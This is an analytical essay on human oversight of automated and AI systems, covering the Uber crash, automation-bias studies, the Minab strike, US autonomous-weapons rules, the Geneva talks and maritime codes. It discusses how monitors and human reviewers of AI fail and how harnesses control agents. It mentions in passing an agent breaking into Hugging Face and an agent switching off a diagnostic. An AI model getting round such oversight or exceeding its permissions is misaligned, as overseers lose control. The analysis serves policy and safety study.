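On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the crash. Vasquez has said that she was checking work messages.

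The Safety Board also described what Uber had done. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. To avoid false alarms, it had also programmed a one-second delay before the car would brake hard. A few months earlier it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Managers could have used video to check whether drivers were watching the road, but they rarely did.

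Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even if the operator had little power to prevent it. This protects the technology and its maker. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

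Vasquez had some power, so she does not fit the description perfectly. The Safety Board thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she deserved part of the blame. But Uber had given one person a task at which people predictably fail, removed the colleague who might have noticed, and did little to check on her. Its managers could have prevented the death with much less effort than it takes to watch an uneventful road night after night. If most careful people would eventually fail at a job, whoever designed the job bears most of the responsibility for the failure.

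### Experiments on oversight

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, some saw advice from an AI and others saw advice from a human analyst, and they could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. If the pattern reflects what people learn, rather than who takes an interest in AI, a short training course could make a reviewer rely on AI too much.

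Longer training may not be enough. In a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had at least 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's advice or ignore it. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the doctors with unaltered advice, so the training did not fully protect them. The trial was small, though, and it had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice.

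Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, a human and an AI together did better than the human alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the human was better, but adding the human tended to make the results worse when the AI was better, with the greatest losses in decision-making tasks. This weakens the case for putting human crews back in charge at the air base, where the system already outperforms them. However, the experiments measured how good the results were, not whether anyone could answer for them, and an average is a poor guide to what the best-designed combination could do.

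In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do most of what the policies require of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look safe and gives the agency somebody else to blame. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their form of oversight works, before they start using it.

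Researchers have recently begun to study how to collect that evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats the quality of oversight as something that people can measure. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage to see whether screeners notice them. An air-defence unit could test its reviewers in the same way with simulated medical flights. The test would cover only errors that somebody had thought of, but the unit would know how often its reviewers catch those.

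### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer looks at every decision and catches 30 of the errors, which leaves 70. But the reviewer also wrongly overrides 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which adds 198 errors. The total rises from 100 to 268. To keep the total from rising, the reviewer could wrongly override at most 30 correct decisions, or about 0.3% of them.

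The numbers are invented, but the relationship is general. If the system's error rate is *e*, the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, and the reviewer wrongly overrides a share *w* of the correct decisions, then review reduces the number of errors only when

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

This counts all errors as equal, which they rarely are. Suppose the 30 errors caught would have been shots at innocent aircraft, and the 198 new errors are hostile drones that the reviewer let through. Review is then worthwhile if a wrong shot is more than 6.6 times as bad as a missed drone. That is probably true if the drones are only taking photographs, but probably not if each is carrying a bomb towards a barracks.

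The example also assumes that the reviewer checks every decision. Suppose instead that the reviewer checks only 500 decisions that the system flags as doubtful, and that these include 60 of its 100 errors. A reviewer with the same abilities would catch 18 of those errors and wrongly override about 9 of the 440 correct decisions, so the total number of errors would fall to 91. Most of the damage in the original example came from letting the reviewer override decisions that the system would not have flagged. Reviewers can be useful even without the power to override, if somebody reads their objections and looks for a pattern.

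Finally, the calculation assigns no value to having someone answerable. A defender of the institutional argument can say that this is worth some extra errors, but 168 more in every 10,000 is a lot to accept. The people harmed by those errors could fairly ask whether someone could have answered for the system's use without overriding its decisions one by one.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts differ, and Iranian state media reported 182 dead. More than 1,000 targets were attacked within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and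 recommending targets. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, and human commanders approved the strike, so the case raises the question of how much control human approval provides.

The physical facts about the site are fairly well established. The school building once belonged to the naval base next door. Commercial satellite images indicate that walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by 2017, and they show a soccer pitch and playground markings by 2018. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

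American responsibility is also well supported, though Washington has not publicly accepted it. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school site had been hit. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". President Trump initially blamed Iran. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its own findings.

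Accounts of why nobody stopped the strike rest mainly on anonymous officials. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what some of them told Bloomberg about the unreleased Pentagon review. Databases still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Target-list work that had once taken hours took minutes. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The military had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and nobody on those teams reviewed the site before the attack.

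Cohen gives a different account in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, and approved the targets anyway for "expediency". If that is right, the commanders' main failing was choosing speed when they had a warning and the power to refuse, rather than automation bias. Both accounts could be true of different people, but they call for different remedies, because better alerts would help an analyst who trusts Maven too much but not a commander who ignores alerts.

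Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. This may well be correct, since a program that processes a false record as designed is not malfunctioning. But after the strike the company added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Features like these might have made the check that people left out, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some inconsistencies.

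A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which is how long each would have received if one person had approved them in sequence. The Pentagon has not said how many people approved targets or when, so the actual time per target is unknown. Fifty people working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each target, and some of the approvals may have come before the war began. There is better evidence of haste in general. Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for additional confirmations, and the former State Department official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that operators' review windows are "exceedingly small".

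More time alone would not have been enough. The database entry listed the school as a military facility, and a reviewer could have reread it for all 72 minutes without finding the error. Checking Google Maps for two minutes might have saved the school.

Disasters of this sort can happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk comes from failing to check the answer afterwards, not from whether a human or a machine decides.

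On that measure the response to Minab was poor. Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official said the independent investigation had replaced it. Cohen's sources added that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although this information might have helped commanders who were still choosing targets. The agency that normally does such reviews also had reason to be cautious, because its director had lost his job after it produced an assessment that undermined the president's claims about earlier strikes on Iran. Human commanders approved the attack, but nine months later nobody had publicly answered for it.

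### The accountability-capability paradox

Engin and colleagues describe what they call the accountability-capability paradox, in which people become less able to usefully second-guess a system, and face more pressure to defer to it, as its performance improves. In their view, deferring to the system on a governing decision amounts to delegating that decision.

The table illustrates this with an invented reviewer who catches 30% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct decisions. These rates stay the same throughout, and only the quality of the system changes.

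| System's errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors after review | Share of overrides that are right | Highest rate of wrong overrides at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 880 | 63% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 268 | 13% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 207 | 1.5% | 0.03% |

The reviewer is usually right to override the worst system, but about 200 of the 203 overrides of the best system are mistakes. A reviewer who knew this would stop overriding the best system, and a sensible manager would encourage it, but the reviewer would then only be signing off on the system's decisions.

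Engin and colleagues conclude that better technology cannot resolve the paradox, and that institutions must keep a human present in core decisions however capable the system becomes. But keeping a human present doesn't resolve the paradox either. They also say that a reviewer without the capacity to contest an output satisfies the form of accountability but not its substance. If better machines take away people's capacity to contest outputs, requiring a person at every decision will produce more and more such reviewers, each of whom could become a moral crumple zone.

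The paradox is milder when people know something the machine does not, such as when a crew member can see a red cross on the fuselage. Suppose reviewers could override the system only when they had independent evidence like this, and they caught just one of the best system's ten errors and made no wrong overrides. Errors would fall only from 10 to 9, but that is better than 207, and the reviewer could give a reason for the override afterwards.

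*Human-controllable AI* suggests that people may need to reduce the speed or scope of a system's autonomous decisions to match what they can supervise. For a benefits agency or a scientific laboratory, this would mostly mean extra expense and delay. At Minab it would have meant fewer targets on the first day, and a military could object that a slower start would have led to deaths among its own soldiers. Slowing down may not be possible when defending against incoming missiles.

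### Deciding earlier

The other main reply is to have people make their decisions earlier, when the system is designed, its limits are set and its deployment is approved. People who can't improve on any single decision the system makes can still judge whether ten errors in 10,000 decisions are acceptable, where the system may operate, and what it must not do without human approval. They have time to think, and they can look at the whole record instead of a single case. Michael Carey's map of the battlefield works this way.

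For software agents, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) places most of this control in the harness, the software around a model that sets its permissions and checks. A less capable model in a strong harness may be more accountable than a better model in a weak one, if the harness limits what the agent can do, stops it before consequential changes, and checks its work without simply repeating its judgment. The agent rescuing a failed simulation could then adjust memory settings freely but would have to stop before switching off a diagnostic. The scientists might see two or three requests a week instead of hundreds, and would have a reason to read each one.

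This does not entirely remove human judgment at the moment of action, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that it should not. Reviewing an action afterwards is too late if nobody can undo it, so people need both the evidence and the power to intervene while they can still change what happens.

Minab supports the case for deciding earlier. An approver on the first day of a war was badly placed to discover that a building had become a school. Before that, people had about nine years to correct the record, and one of them had noticed a change.

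But earlier mistakes also mattered. Somebody left two databases unconnected, somebody cut the civilian-harm teams, and nobody updated the record. This is the problem of many hands, spread over many years. A US official told Cohen that the investigation needed more time because the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That may be true, but an institution that did not want to name anyone would give the same explanation.

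Moving decisions to an earlier stage helps accountability only if named people make them, with the same information, competence, time and freedom to refuse that a reviewer at the screen would need. At Central Command, those people would include whoever decided to cut the civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

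## Rules on the use of force

Many people contributed to the Minab strike over about nine years, and rules on weapons should establish which decisions somebody has to make and answer for. The main US rule on autonomy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version.

Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and could not without banning the autonomous weapons it regulates. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the 2012 version did not require a human in the loop either.

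### Three categories of weapon

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target:

- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

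Semi-autonomous weapons come closest to having a human in the loop, but the human may be unable to intervene in the last few minutes before a strike. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if its crew picks a target and fires so that nothing else is likely to be in view when the missile's sensor switches on.

A "specific target group" has to be a particular formation of tanks, not any tank of a certain model. Michael Carey's drone, cleared to attack any armoured vehicle in one cell of a map, would therefore count as autonomous. Tan describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation it spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they may, a weapon in the more lightly regulated category would be identifying, without human input,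 which tanks belonged to the original formation.

A weapon's category also depends on how people choose to use it. Tan reports that Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but that an operator has made the final decision to attack.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons. It would not have applied to the agent that broke into Hugging Face, even if a military had sent it. It arguably doesn't apply to software like Maven either, since Maven recommends targets but doesn't fire weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026) argues for treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. Doing so could have brought the link between Maven and its outdated database under the directive's testing rules.

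### What "appropriate" requires

The central clause requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Another requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. Neither clause requires a person to approve each target.

The directive deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. Tan cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the United States explained that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. But other clauses make the standard somewhat more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within its commander's intended time, area and other limits, or else break off or request further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its display and know how to switch its functions on and off.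 Testers must try it against an enemy who adapts.

The air base commander could satisfy all this with a careful order in the evening and a well-tested system. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reads the standard more strictly, as requiring that people can always intervene and override the weapon when necessary. The directive's text doesn't quite support this reading, because its definition of autonomous weapons includes weapons without an override. The directive does incorporate a principle that people should be able to deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. A drone out of radio contact could probably meet that principle only by stopping itself.

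### Three officials, twice

The directive is stricter about who must approve a weapon before it is used. Unless a weapon is exempt, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. A second approval is required before the military fields it, with the head of acquisition replacing the head of research. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon allows for human judgment, that its design and intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

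This review is a reasonable answer to the problem of many hands, since anyone investigating a failure would know which offices had approved the weapon. But someone outside those offices has to be able to question their decisions. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review or would need to, so the public can't tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

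The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but not the clause on human judgment. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense and other reporters. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. That criticism is fair if the aim is to keep some decisions away from machines, because a review's outcome depends on what three officials find acceptable.

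### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which he also told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI rapidly.

One of the memorandum's four "pillars" is accountability, which covers censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. It holds commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting Americans' civil liberties but doesn't address who answers when a weapon kills the wrong people. The memorandum also grounds public trust in the military in an "unbroken chain of command and accountability". Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, assess an order that places accountability for AI within this chain instead of with outside regulators. In Bovens's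 terms, the forum would mostly be the actor's own superiors, who may have approved the weapon.

A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could weaken testing and lead to the deaths of American troops, allied troops and civilians in countries that host American forces. After one such incident, the United States might lose access to a base or to a country's airspace. An enemy who knew this would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

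That last point is a good one, because it means errors may be most likely where they do the most political damage. But the letter relies mainly on the performance argument. None of its six questions is about who would answer for a wrong attack, and better testing would address much of Gallego's concern. He came closer to a different objection when he told NOTUS that taking humans out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. More reliable weapons would not remove that danger and might increase it.

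Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about the revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could do more good by writing into law the human role in decisions about force.

The deadline passed on 3 September. By 6 December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revision, so the public text was still the 2023 version. Planning for the weapons was moving faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a 30 November memo about a new headquarters for the military's drones. The Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January and have the headquarters partly working by October 2027.

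### "Ultimate human responsibility"

The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted its own rules in the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), they would keep the directive's phrase about human judgment and add a requirement that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

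This is an odd phrase, because people exercise authority but bear responsibility. A commander can bear responsibility for a weapon that he or she has no power to stop. The more useful requirements are the specific ones:

- Human operators must be able to supervise the weapon.
- It must include a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control.
- It must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
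- The Pentagon must keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The rule on supervision, if read strictly, would go well beyond the directive. Carey's scheme might then be unlawful, because a drone that flies for an hour without a radio link has no supervisor in that time. The rules on records would help investigators after a failure, if the records survived the explosion. Together with the register of near misses, they would also make it harder for a commander to claim ignorance of a weapon's known errors.

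However, the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026, and the draft had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it later that month. The language will be binding only if it is in a final version that both houses pass and the president signs.

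### Judgment, oversight and control

America's allies word their standards differently, as an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's own site, shows. British military policy from November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", and wider British doctrine also refers to "meaningful human control". NATO's principles combine "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. Australia doesn't seem to have settled on a formula, and the article treats the choice as still open.

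Suppose jamming cuts the link to the air-defence system at 2 a.m., and the system keeps firing within the limits of the order the commander wrote that evening. The commander exercised judgment in writing the order, so the American standard may be satisfied. But nobody is overseeing the system now, unless "oversight" includes the order and an inspection the next morning. On Wood's account, the commander still controls the system, having limited what it can do. But if control means being able to stop the system, nobody has control until the link returns.

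The qualifying words make these differences smaller. A British officer could argue that very little oversight is appropriate while the link is down. An American officer could argue that sending a drone over a town without a link would not leave an appropriate level of judgment. The two could easily operate the same battery in the same way, and the detailed rules on testing, time limits and records probably affect what happens more than the choice of noun.

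Diplomats still disagree about how to word the requirement for human involvement. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, the American delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute. Under a standard of control, an investigator would mainly ask whether somebody could have changed the outcome, rather than whether they thought honestly and carefully about the decision, as under a standard of good faith. An officer who had ninety seconds to decide and no evidence of his own could meet the good faith standard but not the control standard.

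### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so states could work on the text without first agreeing whether it would bind them.

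By the summer of 2026 the draft prohibited some autonomous weapons and regulated others. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70 states that were ready to use the draft as a basis for negotiations. On the evening of Friday 4 September, during the experts' last session, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", according to a United Nations transcript. The group officially adopted its report that day, but finished in the early hours of Saturday. Human Rights Watch (2026) described the final version as "significantly watered down", but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules.

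On the last day, Turkey stated for the record that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. If an imported drone failed and killed a farmer, investigators might need that information to learn why, but the company holding it would be in another country.

The full conference met in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed, pro-treaty account of the meeting. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on.

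On the last night, the majority tried to bring in Russia and the United States by giving up the word "protocol" and then accepting an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still included "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, the reference had gone, and states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They left its content and legal force undecided, and either Russia or the United States can still block anything binding.

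### Why they disagree

Supporters of a treaty argue that armies are already using weapons that select their own targets, and that delay puts civilians at risk. They want a binding standard of human judgment and control that covers a weapon from design to use. Campaigners add that nobody might be accountable for what such weapons do.

The Lieber Institute sets out three reasons the United States gives for refusing. The first is that the law of war already requires human judgment when an army distinguishes soldiers from civilians, weighs the harm to civilians against the military gain, and takes precautions. The second is that a fixed standard would hold back US forces against enemies who ignored it. The third is that people are already accountable, because commanders set the limits of a mission, operators monitor it and lawyers review the weapon in advance.

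The argument about enemies has some merit, especially if Russia stays outside a treaty. But Russia could say the same about the United States, and then neither would ever accept a limit. The argument about accountability is weaker, because a list of everyone who is accountable describes the problem of many hands without solving it. After a wrong attack, the lawyer can blame the operator, and the operator can blame the limits the commander set.

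The text the majority wanted would not have been very rigid either. Its supporters spoke of "context-appropriate" judgment and control, which allows about as much discretion as "appropriate levels". A treaty would have differed mainly in who could change it. A president can order the Pentagon to rewrite its directive in 90 days, but cannot rewrite a treaty alone, and other states could accuse the United States of breaking one.

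Russia's reasons at the conference are harder to establish, partly because the decisive meeting was closed. Løvold reports that the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. In earlier rounds, Russia had argued that existing law was enough.

Britain did not join the 42 states that declared in September 2025 that the draft was ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. British doctrine nevertheless includes "meaningful human control", Article 36's own phrase.

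Supporters of a treaty could now go to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution there with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A treaty made that way could set a standard for its members, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

### The Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants specific limits as well as a general standard of human control. Since 2021 it has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest. The first ban follows from the law of war, since commanders can't judge whether using a weapon is lawful if they can't predict what it will do. The second rests largely on the argument from dignity. The Geneva draft did not ban weapons that target people, and on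 3 December, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), the ICRC called on states to revisit such a ban.

Such a ban would be clearer than a rule about appropriate judgment, because it depends on what the weapon is designed to search for. It would cover the Bakhmut drones if they killed everything they detected. It would not cover the Zaporizhzhia drone, which was probably searching for a propane tank, or the air-defence system at the air base. The Red Cross would rely on its restrictions to prevent deaths from weapons outside the ban, for example by keeping them away from places where civilians are present.

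The ban could also forbid a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would. Someone who accepts the argument from dignity can still support the ban, but should admit that more civilians may die as a result.

### Nuclear launch

Agreement is widest on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use them. The Senate committee's draft would forbid the military to let AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and the committee's Republican majority accepted this language from a mostly Democratic bill.

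This is the easiest rule for governments to accept. Leaders give up no power by promising to keep the decision for themselves, and they do not need to make it thousands of times a day. A mistake could kill millions, so people who make the performance argument can support the rule too.

The institutional argument is less persuasive for nuclear weapons than it looks. A president who starts a nuclear war by mistake is responsible for it, but there may be no court or parliament left to demand an explanation. The better reasons for having a human decide are that the human does not want to die and may doubt a warning of attack.

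The rule also does not cover most of what comes before a launch. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons. A rule about the final decision also does not prevent software from detecting an attack, estimating its size and recommending a response. If Petrov had relayed the false warning in 1983, Soviet leaders could have made a fully human decision to launch. To protect against that sort of error, a rule would have to require evidence from outside the warning system.

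Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The agreement he described is much broader than the 2024 statement and, taken literally, would restrict every autonomous weapon in this section. But Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included it. Without a text, nobody can say whether writing an order in the evening counts as taking part. Neither government has promised to let the other check its compliance.

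### Missile and drone defence

A crew under missile attack isn't expected to deliberate as a president would. Suppose a ship's radar detects twenty missiles 40 kilometres away, approaching at 800 metres a second. The crew has 50 seconds before the missiles hit. If one officer had to approve each shot in turn, the officer would have 2.5 seconds per missile, even if the interceptors took no time to fly. Requiring approval for each shot would mean accepting that some missiles would get through.

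The directive therefore exempts many defensive weapons from senior review. Under the main exemption, an operator must supervise the weapon, which must fire at equipment rather than people and be defending an installation or vehicle with people in it. The attack must also be urgent, or so large that it could overwhelm the defence. A separate exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels does not require the attack to be urgent.

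There are good reasons to treat these weapons differently. They fire at incoming objects, usually in an area their crews know well, and people may die if they don't fire. A missile also has no pilot who might be trying to surrender.

But supervision offers less protection than it appears to. The operator must be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a system starts shooting at a flock of birds, an operator can notice and switch it off after losing a few interceptors. If it mistakes a medical flight for a drone, the first shot does all the damage. The operator probably doesn't have time to prevent that shot, though switching the system off can still prevent a second mistake.

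The exemption also depends on what counts as equipment. A drone clearly does, but a crewed aircraft or boat is less clear because it carries people. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define "materiel". A stricter rule could let a system fire by itself at uncrewed targets and require human approval whenever a target might be crewed. This would only help if the system assigned low confidence to doubtful identifications, and the one at the air base identified its target as a drone with high confidence.

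*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the Pentagon's slow process for buying and fielding defences against drones. With drones attacking in larger numbers, delays lead to deaths. But if operators can't prevent the first wrong shot, much of the protection for other aircraft has to come from testing and approval before a system is fielded.

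### Who answers and who decides

The table compares what these rules and proposals would require when a weapon attacks.

| Rule or proposal | What it requires of people | Must a person choose each target? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate judgment and care; senior review unless exempt | No |
| Senate committee's draft | Supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and "ultimate human responsibility" | No, but a human must decide on nuclear launch |
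| British policy | Appropriate oversight | Not in the formula |
| NATO principles | Judgment, care and clear responsibility | Not in the formula |
| Red Cross position | Predictable weapons, with limits on their use | Only when the target is a person |
| US-China statement of 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons |

The rules assign responsibility to people more often than they require a human decision at the moment of attack. This isn't necessarily a mistake, but the rules vary in how much influence over the weapon they give the people they hold responsible.

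The senior reviewers have the most authority. They have time, test results and the power to refuse, and their approval covers every later use of the weapon within its limits. An operator may have only a few seconds and a switch. The directive exempts missile-defence weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them. If such a system shot down a medical flight, none of the three senior officials would have had to approve the system, and the most visible person left to blame would be the operator, who had almost no chance to prevent the accident.

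## Rules for aircraft, ships, cars and rockets

After a crash, people look first to the captain, as they look to the operator after a missile-defence system shoots down the wrong aircraft. But the captain had far more time and control than an operator with only a few seconds and a switch. Civil rules keep a person in command aboard airliners, place that person ashore for some ships, and let some cars and rockets operate without one. These rules are a good test of whether accountability needs a human operator, or only a person or organisation that can answer for the machine.

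### The pilot in command

US federal rules make an aircraft's pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating it and give that pilot final authority over its operation, according to eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, so the pilot can switch off the autopilot. The rule joins responsibility and authority in a single sentence, consistent with the institutional argument that they belong together. The rest of the rule, reprinted in Angle of Attack's *Responsibility and Authority of the Pilot in Command*, lets the pilot break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires, but the pilot must then send a written report if the regulator asks for one.

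An aircraft's captain is accountable for the flight but doesn't make every decision. The autopilot does much of the flying, and on the longest flights other pilots take over while the captain sleeps.

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps, perhaps as a step towards single-pilot flights, according to a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA judged the proposal by whether it would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that, with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The risks included fatigue, drowsiness, a pilot falling ill and the loss of cross-checking, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*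 (2025). That headline overstates the result, because the study found that proof of equal safety was lacking and left open the possibility that new technology could provide it.

None of these reasons concerns accountability. A plane with one pilot still has a pilot in command, so the institutional argument gives no reason to require a second. The performance argument does, but it would weaken if a future automated system could detect that the pilot had collapsed and land the plane. Such a plane could probably also fly without a pilot, and anyone who wanted to keep one would need a reason other than safety.

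### A master on shore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the agency expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032.

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) calls for "a human master responsible" for each ship, however much of the work software does. The master may work from a control centre on shore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time, and each should have time to understand the situation before taking over.

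The code divides decisions between the master and the software. Navigation software may draw up a route, but the master has to approve it and any changes. The software can then steer around other ships by itself. The master must have the means to intervene, and the override should work immediately and independently of the system it overrides. If the ship loses its link to shore, it should, when necessary, enter a fallback state planned in advance. The ship should also keep records for at least 30 days, detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct its automated decisions.

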